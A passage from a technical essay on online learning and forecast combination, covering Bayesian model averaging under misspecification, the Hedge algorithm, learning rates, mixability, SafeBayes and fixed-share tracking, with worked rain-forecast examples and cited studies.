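where Lᵢ is sub-agent i's total log loss so far. The last term penalises moving away from the starting weights. It stays bounded while the gaps between the losses usually grow, so the best single sub-agent normally wins in the end. Jewson presents this as a justification for Bayes' rule that doesn't need any of the models to be true. It works only for someone who wants to minimise this sum, though, and a composite agent that cares about its own forecasts has little reason to.

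### Confident before it is reliable

The 195-day figure describes the average drift, but the actual weights fluctuate widely around it. Each wet day moves the log odds 0.69 nats towards A, and each dry day moves them 1.10 nats towards B. The standard deviation of a day's change is about 0.88 nats, roughly 37 times the average drift. After 195 days, A is still ahead in roughly 36% of runs, and it leads by more than 100 to 1 in about 21% of runs. B would be ahead in 98% of runs after about 15 years.

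Learning is slower when no sub-agent is right than when one is. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider two models of a coin, one giving heads a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8. If the true probability is 0.8, the 0.2 model is ahead after 50 tosses in only about 2 of every 100,000 runs. If the true probability is 0.6, neither model is right, and the 0.2 model, which is further from the truth, is ahead in about one run in ten.

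Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied what happens when two models are equally wrong. They were trying to explain why Bayesian methods so often give near-certain probabilities to evolutionary trees, including trees that contradict one another. In their simplest example, a coin is fair and the two models put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. One model, determined by chance, has a weight above 0.99 in about 73% of data sets after 1,000 tosses and in about 99% after a million, although one might hope that the weights would stay near one half because neither model is better.

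Yang and Zhu then change the first model from 0.4 to 0.42, making it slightly less wrong. It must eventually get nearly all the weight, but after 1,000 tosses the worse model still has a weight above 0.99 in 14.8% of data sets. The chance of such a mistake stays above 1% from 36 to 11,611 tosses. If both models instead err in the same direction, as 0.4 and 0.42 do, the better one soon dominates.

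When two models are exactly equally good, even a very large weight isn't permanent. The log odds follow a random walk, so the model with the larger weight can keep changing. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Bayesian learning as a way of allocating trust among experts with a limit on the loss. It adds that if no hypothesis is true, the weights can oscillate forever and the forecasts may be badly calibrated. In the rain example, the agent would eventually forecast a 40% chance of rain in a place where it rains 60% of the time.

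Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found similar behaviour in two published analyses. The first was a well-known comparison of nine versions of a macroeconomic model, which gave one version a probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times and recalculated the probabilities. In 35% of the resamples one version got more than 0.99, and five different versions did so at least once. The economists who made the original comparison had kept using their base version, although they had given it a probability of 0.01. The second was a study of which brain regions receive auditory input during speech. It gave one region a probability of 1.00 after rounding, yet some resamples conclusively supported a different region.

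Oelrich and colleagues then worked out when such overconfidence is likely in linear regression. It is worse when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when they are flexible in ways they don't share, and when they understate how variable the data are. A and B meet the first condition. If they forecast 0.65 and 0.55 instead of 0.8 and 0.4, the daily noise in their log odds would fall from 0.88 nats to about 0.20.

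*Bayesian Model Averaging*, an overview of the method, points out that analysts often choose one model and then proceed as if it had generated the data. Averaging is meant to reduce the overconfidence this causes, and the overview reports examples in which it predicted new data better. Averaging helps while several models have substantial weights, but once one has a weight of 0.99, the result is hardly different from choosing that model outright.

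### Averaging is not combination

Minka's *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (2002) responds to benchmark tests in which the computer scientist Pedro Domingos found that Bayesian averaging did worse than other ways of combining models. Minka thought the results unsurprising because Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data. Its weights are spread out only because there aren't yet enough data to tell which one, and Minka calls this "soft model selection".

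Minka's example has three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, and to class "x" otherwise. Each circle is also a hypothesis, which classifies a point as "o" if it lies inside that circle. An unweighted majority vote among the three hypotheses is always right. But the circles aren't placed quite symmetrically, so one fits the data slightly better than the others. Bayesian averaging gradually gives that one all the weight, and becomes less accurate on new points as the training data increase. Minka adds that the same thing would happen with error rates as close as 20% and 19.99%.

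The vote works because the three hypotheses make different mistakes, and when one is wrong the other two correct it. The errors of A and B also offset each other, since one forecasts too much rain and the other too little. Their individual records don't show how well they do this, so a rule that uses only those records can't reward a good combination.

Waxman and colleagues tested both cases in simulations with 15 regression models. In the open case, each model used only one of 15 weak predictors. Bayesian averaging put essentially all its weight on one model and predicted much worse than methods that learn the weights of a mixture, such as stacking. In the closed case, one of the models used all 15 predictors and was correct. Averaging did well there, and the mixture methods did almost as well.

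### Giving the mixture a prior weight

A Bayesian can reply that the mistake was in the prior. The agent gave all its probability to "A is right" and "B is right", which amounts to being certain that the chance of rain isn't 0.6. Bayes' rule can't correct that, because multiplying a weight of zero by anything leaves it at zero.

In this example, the repair is to add a sub-agent C that always forecasts 0.6, with a starting weight of 0.01, and to give A and B 0.495 each. If it rains on 60% of days, C comes to hold most of the weight, and by the guarantee the composite agent's total loss never exceeds C's by more than ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. An agent stuck with B's forecast would exceed C's loss by that much in 57 days. If A turns out to be right, including C raises the limit on the agent's regret against A by only 0.01 nats.

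Minka makes the same proposal in general form, assuming that some linear combination of the hypotheses generated the data and putting the prior on the combinations. In the circles example, this converges on the equal vote. It leads to more regret than adding C, because the agent has to learn a continuous quantity. Easley and colleagues cite a result that, for a prior spread over a d-dimensional range of models, the regret grows like (d/2) ln T if the true model is in that range. With A and B there is one free weight, so this term is about 3.5 nats after 1,000 days, much less than the 81 nats that 0.081 nats a day adds up to over the same period.

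The reply is correct, but the agent's success then depends on somebody having thought of the right mixture, or of a family that contains it. Mixtures of A and B can only forecast a chance of rain between 0.4 and 0.8, so none of them is right if it rains on 90% of days. And if wet days tend to follow wet days, no fixed mixture of A and B is right, since neither sub-agent looks at yesterday's weather.

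Adding more models doesn't always help either. Grünwald and van Ommen simulated a regression in which about half the data points were noisy and the rest lay exactly on the true line, while every model assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The best available model was simple, but as the data increased, the Bayesian weights moved to increasingly complicated models. Up to about 100 data points, the squared error averaged around three times what it should have been. The log loss stayed low, as guaranteed. A mixture of individually poor models achieved a lower log loss than the simple model, but its average prediction was bad.

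Including every mixture of the models would remove the problem, but for ordinary regression that would require mixtures with any number of components, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical. They suggest keeping the same models and making the weights respond less to each outcome.

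## Multiplicative weights and the learning rate

Grünwald and van Ommen's suggestion needs a number that sets how strongly the weights respond to each outcome. In online learning this number is the learning rate, written η, and the standard rule that uses it is the Hedge algorithm. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, traces the algorithm to papers by Vovk in 1990 and by Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. After every round, the composite agent does two things:

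1. It multiplies each sub-agent's weight by exp(−η × the sub-agent's latest loss).
2. It divides each weight by the total, so that the weights again sum to one.

The loss can be any number between 0 and 1, such as a squared error or a measure of how badly a decision turned out. In Seldin's version, the agent draws one sub-agent at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and follows it. Its expected loss is the weighted average of the sub-agents' losses. For squared error and other convex losses, an agent that follows the linear pool never does worse than this average.

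Multiplicative weights doesn't require any sub-agent to be right, so a weight is no longer the probability that a model is true, only a summary of the sub-agent's past losses. The losses don't need to follow a stable pattern either. Seldin lets an adversary choose all the losses before the first round, in whatever way is hardest for the agent. Spam filtering is a practical example, because spammers change their messages to get past the filter.

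An adversary can easily beat the obvious alternative to Hedge, which is to follow the sub-agent with the lowest total loss so far. Suppose A loses 0.5 in the first round and B loses nothing. From then on, whichever is ahead loses 1 and the other loses 0. The lead switches every round, so an agent that follows the leader loses 1 each time, while A and B each lose about half as much in total. Hedge avoids this because small changes in total losses make only small changes in its weights.

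### The regret bound

The proof of Hedge's guarantee is short. Suppose n sub-agents start with equal weights, and let Lᵢ be sub-agent i's total loss so far. Its weight is then proportional to exp(−ηLᵢ). Let S be the sum of exp(−ηLᵢ) over all the sub-agents, so S starts at n.

In each round, S changes by a factor equal to the weighted average of exp(−η × loss). For any z ≥ 0, e^(−z) is at most 1 − z + z²/2. Since no loss exceeds 1, the factor is at most 1 − ηm + η²/2, where m is the agent's expected loss in that round. This in turn is at most exp(−ηm + η²/2). Multiplying the factors for T rounds gives

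S ≤ n × exp(−ηM + η²T/2),

where M is the agent's total expected loss. But S is also at least as large as any one of its terms, including exp(−ηL*) for the best sub-agent, whose total loss is L*. Combining the two inequalities and taking logarithms gives

M − L* ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/2.

The left-hand side is the regret. A low rate makes the first term large because the agent is slow to find the best sub-agent, while a high rate makes the second term large because the agent overreacts to individual rounds. The sum is smallest at η = √(2 ln n ÷ T), where the bound is √(2T ln n).

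With ten sub-agents and 1,000 rounds, the best rate is about 0.068 and the regret is at most 68, or 0.068 a round. Over 100,000 rounds the limit is 679, or about 0.007 a round. A finer analysis, which uses the rate √(8 ln n ÷ T), halves these limits, to 34 for 1,000 rounds. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits this rate to Freund and Schapire.

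No algorithm can do much better against every possible table of losses. Seldin argues this by letting a fair coin decide whether each sub-agent loses 0 or 1 in each round. Any algorithm's expected loss is then T/2, but the luckiest sub-agent loses less. When T and n are both large, the expected gap is close to √(½T ln n), which matches the finer bound. For ten sub-agents and 1,000 rounds, the actual expected gap is about 24, below the formula's 34 because n is small. This part of the regret doesn't reflect any mistake by the agent, since no sub-agent in the example has any skill.

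### What the rate does to A and B

Under log loss, a sub-agent that assigned probability p to the outcome has a loss of −ln p, so Hedge multiplies its weight by exp(η ln p) = p^η. When the learning rate η is 1, the factor is p, and Hedge is exactly Bayesian model averaging. Waxman and colleagues credit this connection to Vovk.

In the rain example, a wet day multiplies the odds on A by 2^η and a dry day divides them by 3^η.

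| Learning rate | Factor after a wet day | Factor after a dry day | Forecast after one wet day | Odds on A after ten wet days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.600 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.58 | 0.634 | 32 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.667 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.720 | about a million to 1 |

Bayes' rule guarantees that regret stays below a constant, but learning rates above one do not. In the earlier example, a trick coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and there is one sub-agent for each possibility. If heads and tails alternate, an agent with a rate of one loses 1.83 nats on each pair of tosses, the same as either sub-agent. At a rate of two it loses 2.14, because after each head it is too confident of another. Its regret grows by 0.31 nats a pair, reaching 154 nats after 1,000 tosses. At a rate of 0.5 it loses 1.61 nats a pair and beats both sub-agents.

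With a learning rate η below one, the bound on regret still doesn't grow over time, but it is looser. If n sub-agents start with equal weights, regret is at most (ln n)/η, so the bound for A and B is 0.69 nats at a rate of one and 6.9 nats at a rate of 0.1. If it rains on 80% of days, as A forecasts, A's lead, growing at its average pace, reaches 100 to 1 in about 14 days at a rate of one and 137 days at a rate of 0.1.

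This slowness is useful when it rains on 60% of days. At a rate of one, A misleadingly leads by more than 100 to 1 after 195 days in about 21% of runs, which almost never happens at a rate of 0.1. But the rate scales the drift and the noise in the log odds equally, so with equal starting weights it can't change which sub-agent is ahead on a given day. B still comes to dominate, though it takes about 1,950 days instead of 195 to reach 100 to 1 on average.

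The choice of loss, however, can change which sub-agent dominates. If it rains on 61% of days, A has the lower expected squared error, because its forecast of 0.8 is closer to 0.61 than B's forecast of 0.4, but B has the lower expected log loss. The agent would therefore end up following A under squared error and B under log loss.

### Why some losses allow a constant bound

Hedge's general bound grows with the square root of T, while the bound for log loss doesn't grow at all. Vovk's aggregating algorithm explains the difference. *The Aggregating Algorithm and Laissez-Faire Investment* (Kalnishkan, 2009) describes the algorithm in terms of money. The agent divides a notional capital of 1 among the sub-agents and leaves each to manage its own share. A sub-agent that starts with wᵢ and whose total loss is Lᵢ now has wᵢ × exp(−ηLᵢ), and its weight is its fraction of the current total capital.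 These are the same weights as in Hedge, but the agent may combine them into a forecast differently.

The agent looks for a forecast that keeps its own capital, exp(−η × its own total loss), at least as large as the sub-agents' combined capital. To do this, its loss on each possible outcome must be no more than

−(1/η) × ln [w₁ exp(−ηℓ₁) + … + wₙ exp(−ηℓₙ)],

where ℓᵢ is what sub-agent i would lose on that outcome and the weights are the current ones. If the agent can always meet this limit, its capital is never less than any one sub-agent's, and its regret against sub-agent i never exceeds (1/η) ln(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is the starting share. A loss is called mixable at rate η if a suitable forecast exists for every set of weights and sub-agents' forecasts.

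A simple test has two sub-agents with equal weights, one certain of rain and the other certain of a dry day. By symmetry, the agent can't do better than to forecast a 0.5 chance of rain.

| Loss | Loss from forecasting 0.5 | Limit at rate 1 | Limit at rate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| Squared error | 0.250 | 0.380 | 0.283 |
| Absolute error | 0.500 | 0.380 | 0.283 |

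Log loss is mixable at learning rates up to 1, squared error at rates up to 2, and absolute error at no positive rate (Kalnishkan).

Absolute error fails because hedging doesn't reduce it. A forecast of 0.5 loses 0.5 whatever happens, which is the average of the two sub-agents' losses. The limit is always below that average. At a rate of 0.1, for example, it is 0.4875, so the agent's loss exceeds it by 0.0125. For losses between 0 and 1, the excess is at most η/8 a round. Adding up the excess over T rounds gives a regret of at most (ln n)/η + ηT/8, and choosing η to minimize this gives the tighter square-root bound for Hedge.

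*Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2007) includes a proof of a theorem by Chris Watkins. Under the theorem's mild conditions, an agent can guarantee a constant regret if and only if the loss is mixable, and the smallest such constant is ln n divided by the highest rate at which the loss is mixable.

For log loss, the forecast that meets the limit is the ordinary linear pool, but for other losses it can differ. Vovk and Zhdanov derive it for the Brier score, which sums the squared errors over all the outcomes. With two outcomes, the Brier score is twice the squared error, so the highest rate is 1 instead of 2. In the rain example with equal weights, their formula gives a 0.585 chance of rain, slightly below the linear pool's 0.6.

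### Tests on bookmakers' odds

Vovk and Zhdanov tested the algorithm on two sets of betting odds, treating each bookmaker as a sub-agent. The football data covered 6,473 English league matches over three seasons from 2005, with odds from eight bookmakers. The tennis data covered 10,087 matches from 2004 to 2007, with odds from four. They converted the odds to probabilities by taking reciprocals and rescaling them to sum to one.

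They compared the algorithm's total Brier score over time with that of the best bookmaker so far. The bookmaker's largest lead was 1.16 for football and 1.20 for tennis, within the theoretical guarantees of at most ln 8 ≈ 2.08 and ln 4 ≈ 1.39. They also tried several other rules on the same data.

| Rule | Largest lead, football | Largest lead, tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregating algorithm | 1.16 | 1.20 |
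| The same weights with the linear pool | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| Bayes' rule (weights based on log loss) | 1.06 | 4.65 |
| Hedge, at the best rate in hindsight | 2.37 | 1.42 |
| Following the leader | 2.80 | 1.56 |
| Equal weights | 2.54 | 3.79 |

The special forecasting formula made little difference here, and the plain linear pool did slightly better with the same weights. Bayes' rule did best on football and worst on tennis. Its guarantee limits log loss but not the Brier score. Hedge followed one randomly drawn bookmaker for each match, so it lost the benefit of averaging.

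A single match can add as much as 2 to a Brier score, so even a lead of 4.65 over 10,087 matches is small. The bookmakers were competing with one another, and most performed similarly on the football data. The results show the guarantee is fairly tight on real data, but they are a weak test of whether learning the weights is worth the effort.

Mhammedi and Williamson (2018), in *Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent*, asked whether a different way of updating the weights could improve on the aggregating algorithm. They studied a family of rules that trade off the sub-agents' latest losses against a penalty for moving the weights. The rules differ in how they measure that movement. Relative entropy, which leads to the exponential update, gives the lowest worst-case regret in this family for every mixable loss they considered.

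But data are rarely the worst case, so they also proposed an adaptive version. It subtracts a fraction of each sub-agent's average loss so far from its latest loss before updating the weights. A sub-agent with high past losses therefore loses less weight for its next mistake and can recover sooner. In their example, one sub-agent always gives the true outcome a probability of 1/2, and the other gives it 1/4 for 50 rounds and 3/4 afterwards. The adaptive version's total loss ends about 5 below the better sub-agent's, while the ordinary algorithm's ends about 0.69 above it.

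They then tested both algorithms on English football from 2005 to 2009 and from 2009 to 2013, using nine bookmakers for the later period. By the end of each period, the adaptive version had beaten both the best bookmaker and the ordinary algorithm. In this test, it subtracted half the average loss. For a sub-agent with steady losses, this has the same effect on the weights as halving the learning rate, so some of the gain may have come from slower updating.

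The adaptive version can also do much worse than the ordinary one on other data. To guard against this, Mhammedi and Williamson treat the two algorithms as sub-agents and combine them with another aggregating algorithm. For the Brier score, this adds at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the ordinary algorithm's worst-case regret. The combination also beat the best bookmaker in both periods.

### Setting the rate from the data

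The best rate for Hedge depends on T, which the agent may not know. With the "doubling trick", the agent guesses T, runs Hedge with the best rate for that guess, and restarts with a larger guess when that many rounds have passed. It can instead lower the rate gradually. According to *A parameter-free hedging algorithm* (2009), using the rate √(8 ln n ÷ t) in round t keeps the regret below √(2T ln n) plus a term of order ln n, for every T at once. The paper also proposes a variant of Hedge that has no learning rate to set, although its bound against the best sub-agent is somewhat worse.

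A falling rate delays the collapse onto one sub-agent but doesn't prevent it. Suppose it rains on 60% of days, and the agent applies this schedule to the log losses of A and B, recalculating the weights each day from the total losses. The average gap between the total losses grows in proportion to t, while the rate falls only as 1/√t. B's average lead still reaches 100 to 1, but after about 19 years instead of 195 days.

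These schedules guard against the worst case, so they can be needlessly cautious. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) points out that on easy data even following the leader can have constant regret. For example, if one sub-agent is better than the others by a steady margin, the agent loses little by committing to it early. But the agent doesn't know in advance whether the data will be easy.

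Some algorithms therefore set the rate from what has happened so far. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) describes rates that give a bound based on the variation in the observed losses instead of on T. The variation is never more than T. If it were 10 over 1,000 rounds, the main term of the bound would be ten times smaller. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) uses a simpler method. It starts with a high rate, about 2.1 for ten sub-agents, and keeps a running total based on the regrets in each round. When the total reaches 1, it halves the rate and restarts, and it lowers the rate again when the total reaches 4, so the rate stays high for longer if the total grows slowly.

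*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes the same tradeoff, with low rates more stable against adversarial noise and better for long runs, and high rates faster to adjust and better when there are many options. It defines the rate slightly differently, so that at a rate of 1, a payoff of 1 doubles an option's weight instead of multiplying it by e ≈ 2.72. A rate from one paper may therefore need converting before it is used in another paper's formula. It also has to change if the losses are in different units.

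### Rates below one when every model is wrong

Statisticians call Bayesian updating with a rate below one "tempered" or "generalized" Bayes. The case for it is that the ordinary rule overstates the strength of the evidence when every model is wrong.

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains how a lower rate can correct this. At a low enough rate, tempered updating of the wrong models gives the same weights as ordinary updating of a hypothetical set of models that includes the truth. In the rain example, where it rains on 60% of days, the critical rate is about 0.062. At that rate, a wet day multiplies the odds on A by 2^0.062 ≈ 1.044 and a dry day by about 0.935. Ordinary Bayes' rule would move the odds by the same factors if A put the chance of rain at 0.626 and the other model put it at 0.6.

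The model that puts the chance of rain at 0.6 is true, and it stands in for B. Under Bayes' rule with equal starting weights, the chance that a false model ever leads the true one by 100 to 1 is at most 1%. At a rate of 0.062, the chance that A ever leads B by 100 to 1 is therefore also at most 1%, a protection the agent lacks at a rate of one. The lower rate also slows learning when one of the models is right, raising the limit on the regret from 0.69 nats to about 11.

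Finding the critical rate this way requires knowing the true chance of rain. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm instead estimates a suitable rate from the data:

1. Choose a list of candidate rates, starting at one and going down in equal ratios.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order. Before each outcome, calculate the tempered weights from the earlier outcomes.
3. When the outcome arrives, record the weighted average of the models' log losses.
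4. Choose the rate with the lowest total, or the highest such rate if there is a tie.

Step 3 uses the average of the models' losses, not the loss of their average forecast. Grünwald and van Ommen found that using the loss of the average forecast tends to select a rate close to one, which doesn't help. A mixture can have a low log loss even when its weights are on bad models, but the average of the models' losses will then be high. Putting a prior on the rate and learning it by Bayes' rule didn't lower the rate nearly enough either.

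In the regression problem where ordinary Bayes moved towards ever more complicated models, SafeBayes set the learning rate to about 0.4 in one example with 100 data points and predicted very well. Across the experiments, it had much lower squared error than ordinary Bayes when the models were wrong, and was hardly worse when they were right. The evidence comes mainly from simulations with a particular kind of error in the models, and Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to find out whether real data cause similar problems.

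They also say that ordinary Bayes is "just fine" for someone who cares only about log loss. SafeBayes is for other goals, such as a low squared error or an accurate estimate of one's own error. It is therefore less useful for a composite agent that is scored by log loss. With rain on 60% of days, SafeBayes would not reward the agent for keeping the equal mixture of A and B, because it uses only the average of their losses. At any fixed learning rate above zero, the weights would eventually move away from equal.

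## Tracking a best sub-agent that changes over time

Bayes' rule and Hedge with a constant learning rate count old losses as heavily as recent ones, so the weights adjust slowly when a different sub-agent becomes the best.

Suppose it rains on 80 of the first 100 days, as A forecasts. A's lead over B reaches 80 ln 2 − 20 ln 3 ≈ 33.5 nats, which leaves B with a weight of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Then the climate changes, and it rains on 40% of days, as B forecasts. B gains 0.382 nats a day on average, so it needs about 88 days to catch up. For nearly all of that time, the composite agent keeps forecasting a 0.8 chance of rain. A lower learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks A's lead and B's daily gains by the same factor.

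The Bayesian guarantee still holds, but it is relative to the best single sub-agent over the whole period, and each sub-agent was wrong for half of that time. If 40 of the second 100 days are wet, the agent ends about 34 nats behind a forecaster who followed A for the first 100 days and B for the next 100.

### The fixed share algorithm

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, took that kind of forecaster as the standard of comparison. They split the run into segments and compared the agent's loss with the sum of the losses of the best sub-agent in each segment. Their fixed share algorithm adds one step to the Bayesian update. After each outcome, the composite agent does two things:

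1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, or by Hedge for losses other than log loss. Call the updated weights vᵢ.
2. It takes a fraction α of every weight, the sharing rate, and divides the proceeds equally among all n sub-agents.

The new weight is therefore

wᵢ = (1 − α)vᵢ + α/n.

In the original version, each sub-agent shares weight only with the other n − 1, which is the same rule with a slightly different α.

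With a sharing rate of 1%, the second step has little effect at first. After one wet day, A's weight is 0.665 instead of 0.667. But it keeps every weight at or above α/n, which is 0.005 for two sub-agents, so B never falls far behind. The table shows the example if every day moves the log odds by its average amount. The last column gives the most that sharing can add to the agent's regret against A in a year if A stays the best.

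| Sharing rate | B's weight when the climate changes | Days for B to catch up | Highest yearly cost if nothing changes, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 88 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 16 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 4 | 18.7 |

The values in the last column follow from step 2. With two sub-agents, each keeps at least a fraction 1 − α/2 of its weight each day, so the daily loss of weight adds at most −ln(1 − α/2) to the regret. This addition is small but recurs every day, whereas the Bayesian limit of 0.69 nats covers the whole run.

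The floor hurts the agent by keeping some weight on poor sub-agents, so no sub-agent can ever have all of it. If there are 1,000 sub-agents and 999 of them are useless, a 1% sharing rate leaves those 999 with nearly 1% of the total weight, however long their bad record becomes. But the floor also lets a sub-agent recover after it gives zero probability to something that then happens. Its weight returns to α/n the next day, whereas Bayes' rule would leave it at zero.

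Sharing doesn't solve the problem of a world where it rains on 60% of days. At a 1% sharing rate, the weights no longer collapse permanently onto B, but they swing between A and B instead of settling near the equal mixture.

### A prior over sequences of sub-agents

*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) explains why the sharing step is consistent with Bayes' rule, although it looks like a departure from it. The composite agent has a prior over sequences of sub-agents, such as "A for 100 days, then B", instead of a prior over individual sub-agents. Each sequence's forecast for a given day is the forecast of the sub-agent listed for that day, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of the sequences. A's weight tomorrow is the total probability of the sequences that list A for tomorrow.

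In terms of the lottery, fixed share draws a sub-agent on the first day and draws again with probability α on each later day. Setting α to 0 leaves only the first draw, which is Bayesian model averaging, and setting it to 1 gives a new draw every day, which is fixed linear weights.

At a 1% rate, the probability of two wet days is 0.99 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.3996. Dividing by the 0.60 chance of rain today gives a 0.666 chance of rain tomorrow after a wet day, which matches the linear pool's forecast with A's new weight of 0.665. An agent that prices two-day tickets this way avoids the £4 loss.

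Over 200 days there are 2²⁰⁰ sequences of A and B, far too many to list. But the chance of a new draw doesn't depend on earlier draws, so the agent needs only one weight for each sub-agent. This makes the algorithm as fast as ordinary Bayesian averaging.

The guarantee follows from the prior. A sequence with k switches over T rounds has a prior probability of at least (1/n)^(k+1) × α^k × (1 − α)^(T−1−k). The agent's regret against it is at most minus the logarithm of that number:

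(k + 1) ln n + k ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − k) ln[1/(1 − α)].

The first term accounts for identifying the sub-agent to follow in each segment, the second for the switches, and the third for the rounds on which the agent allowed for a switch that didn't happen. In the 200-day example with a 1% switching rate, the terms are 1.4, 4.6 and 2.0 nats. Fixed share therefore ends at most 8 nats behind the forecaster who switched from A to B on the right day, compared with 34 for Bayesian averaging.

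Markovich and Puchkin (2024), in *Score-based Change Point Detection via Tracking the Best of Infinitely Many Experts*, use this difference to detect changes in the data. They run exponential weighting and a version of fixed share side by side. Their losses are almost equal while nothing changes, but the gap grows quickly after a change, so they treat a large gap as a sign that the data have changed.

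The bound is lowest at α = k/(T − 1), the actual frequency of switches. The last two terms are then at most k ln[(T − 1)/k] + k, so the regret grows only logarithmically with T for a fixed number of switches. This holds for log loss and, with a different constant, for other mixable losses. For bounded losses in general, *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives a regret bound of order √(Tk ln(nT)).

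Choosing among these rules therefore requires an assumption about how often the best sub-agent is likely to change. A rate of 1% per day means a new draw every 100 days on average. With two sub-agents, half of the draws pick the same one again, so the best sub-agent changes about every 200 days.

Koolen and de Rooij warned in 2008 against taking the prior too literally, as a belief about which sequence is "true". The sub-agents forecast the weather but don't produce it, and a mixture of many sequences can forecast much better than any one of them. With rain on 60% of days, a rate of 1 gives perfect forecasts from the equal mixture, even though A and B don't take turns being right.

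A poor guess at the sharing rate can add a lot of loss. A theorem by Monteleoni and Jaakkola, which Koolen and de Rooij derive again, limits the extra loss to T − 1 times the relative entropy from the best rate in hindsight to the rate used. If the best rate is 0.005 over 1,000 rounds, using 0.05 can add up to 34.5 nats, while using 0.0005 can add only about 7. An agent whose guess could be off by a factor of ten in either direction therefore risks more loss by setting the rate too high than by setting it too low.

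### Learning the sharing rate

The agent can instead learn the rate. In universal share, which Volf and Willems introduced as the "switching method", the agent puts a prior on the rate and updates it by Bayes' rule. Koolen and de Rooij show that over T rounds this loses at most ln 2 + ½ ln T nats more than fixed share with the best rate in hindsight, which is 4.1 nats for 1,000 rounds. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, also found that learning the rate adds the same loss as estimating the bias of a coin.

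The drawback of universal share is that its total computing time grows with the square of T, because it has to track every possible number of switches so far. A faster method is to run several copies of fixed share with different rates and combine them. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) does this with Hedge. Under log loss, Bayesian averaging over ten equally weighted copies would add at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats to the loss of the best copy.

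An algorithm can also lower the switching rate on a schedule instead of estimating it. A rate of about 1/t in round t adds roughly ln T to the regret bound for each switch, and the algorithm doesn't need to know the number of switches. But the bound grows with ln T even if the best sub-agent never changes, because the prior implied by this schedule makes another switch certain eventually.

The switch distribution removes this problem by assigning some probability to no further switches. It suits a group of sub-agents that learn at different speeds. A simple model often predicts best when data are scarce, but a complex model that contains the truth later overtakes it and stays ahead. Bayesian averaging is late to favor the complex model, because that model must first make up for its early losses. The switch distribution can switch as soon as the complex model starts to predict better, and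 it still settles on the true model in the long run. Koolen and de Rooij give a simplified version in which the sharing rate falls somewhat faster than 1/t.

The next table gives their bounds for ten sub-agents over 1,000 rounds. Each entry is the most the rule can lose, in nats, relative to the best sequence with the stated number of switches.

| Rule | No switches | Five switches |
|---|---|---|
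| Bayesian model averaging | 2.3 | No fixed limit |
| Fixed share at a rate of 0.005 | 7.3 | 45.3 |
| Universal share | 6.4 | 49.4 |
| Rate falling as 1/t | 10.2 | 56.3 |
| Simplified switch distribution | 3.3 | 68.7 |

The figure of 68.7 allows for a switch near the end of the run. If all five switches happen in the first 50 rounds, the limit for the simplified switch distribution is 48.3, however long the run continues.

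### Remembering earlier leaders

Fixed share divides the shared weight equally, so a sub-agent that used to be best gets no more of it than one that never did well. This is wasteful if a few sub-agents out of many take turns being best. Yoav Freund posed the problem of doing better, and Bousquet and Warmuth solved it in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (2002). Their algorithm stores the weights from step 1 of every past round, and in step 2 it divides the shared fraction according to a mixture of those old weights.

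Suppose there are 1,000 sub-agents, of which only A and B are ever good. A is best for 100 days, B is best for the next 100, and then A is best again. At a 1% sharing rate, fixed share gives A 0.00001 of the total weight each day. The new algorithm shares the 1% in proportion to the average of all past weights, which is nearly half on A, so A gets about 0.005, or 500 times as much. That is a head start of 6.2 nats, which A would otherwise need almost 19 days to gain.

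The plain average of past weights takes little memory, because the agent only needs to keep a running average. Bousquet and Warmuth obtain better bounds by giving recent weights more influence, roughly in proportion to 1 divided by their age. An exact version must store every past set of weights, but they show how to approximate it by storing a number of sets that grows only as ln t.

The new algorithm's worst-case bound can be weaker than fixed share's over a long run. Fixed share's bound includes ln n for every time a sub-agent is named. The new bound includes one term for identifying the small pool and then only terms for choosing within it, but it counts the timing of the switches twice. With 1,000 sub-agents, a pool of three and 20 switches, naming adds about 145 nats to fixed share's bound and 42 to the new one, a difference of 103. Over 1,000 rounds, counting the timing a second time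 adds about 78 nats, so the new bound is still 25 nats lower. Over 10,000 rounds it adds about 124 nats, which makes the new bound higher. Since these are worst-case bounds, the new algorithm may still do better in practice on a long run.

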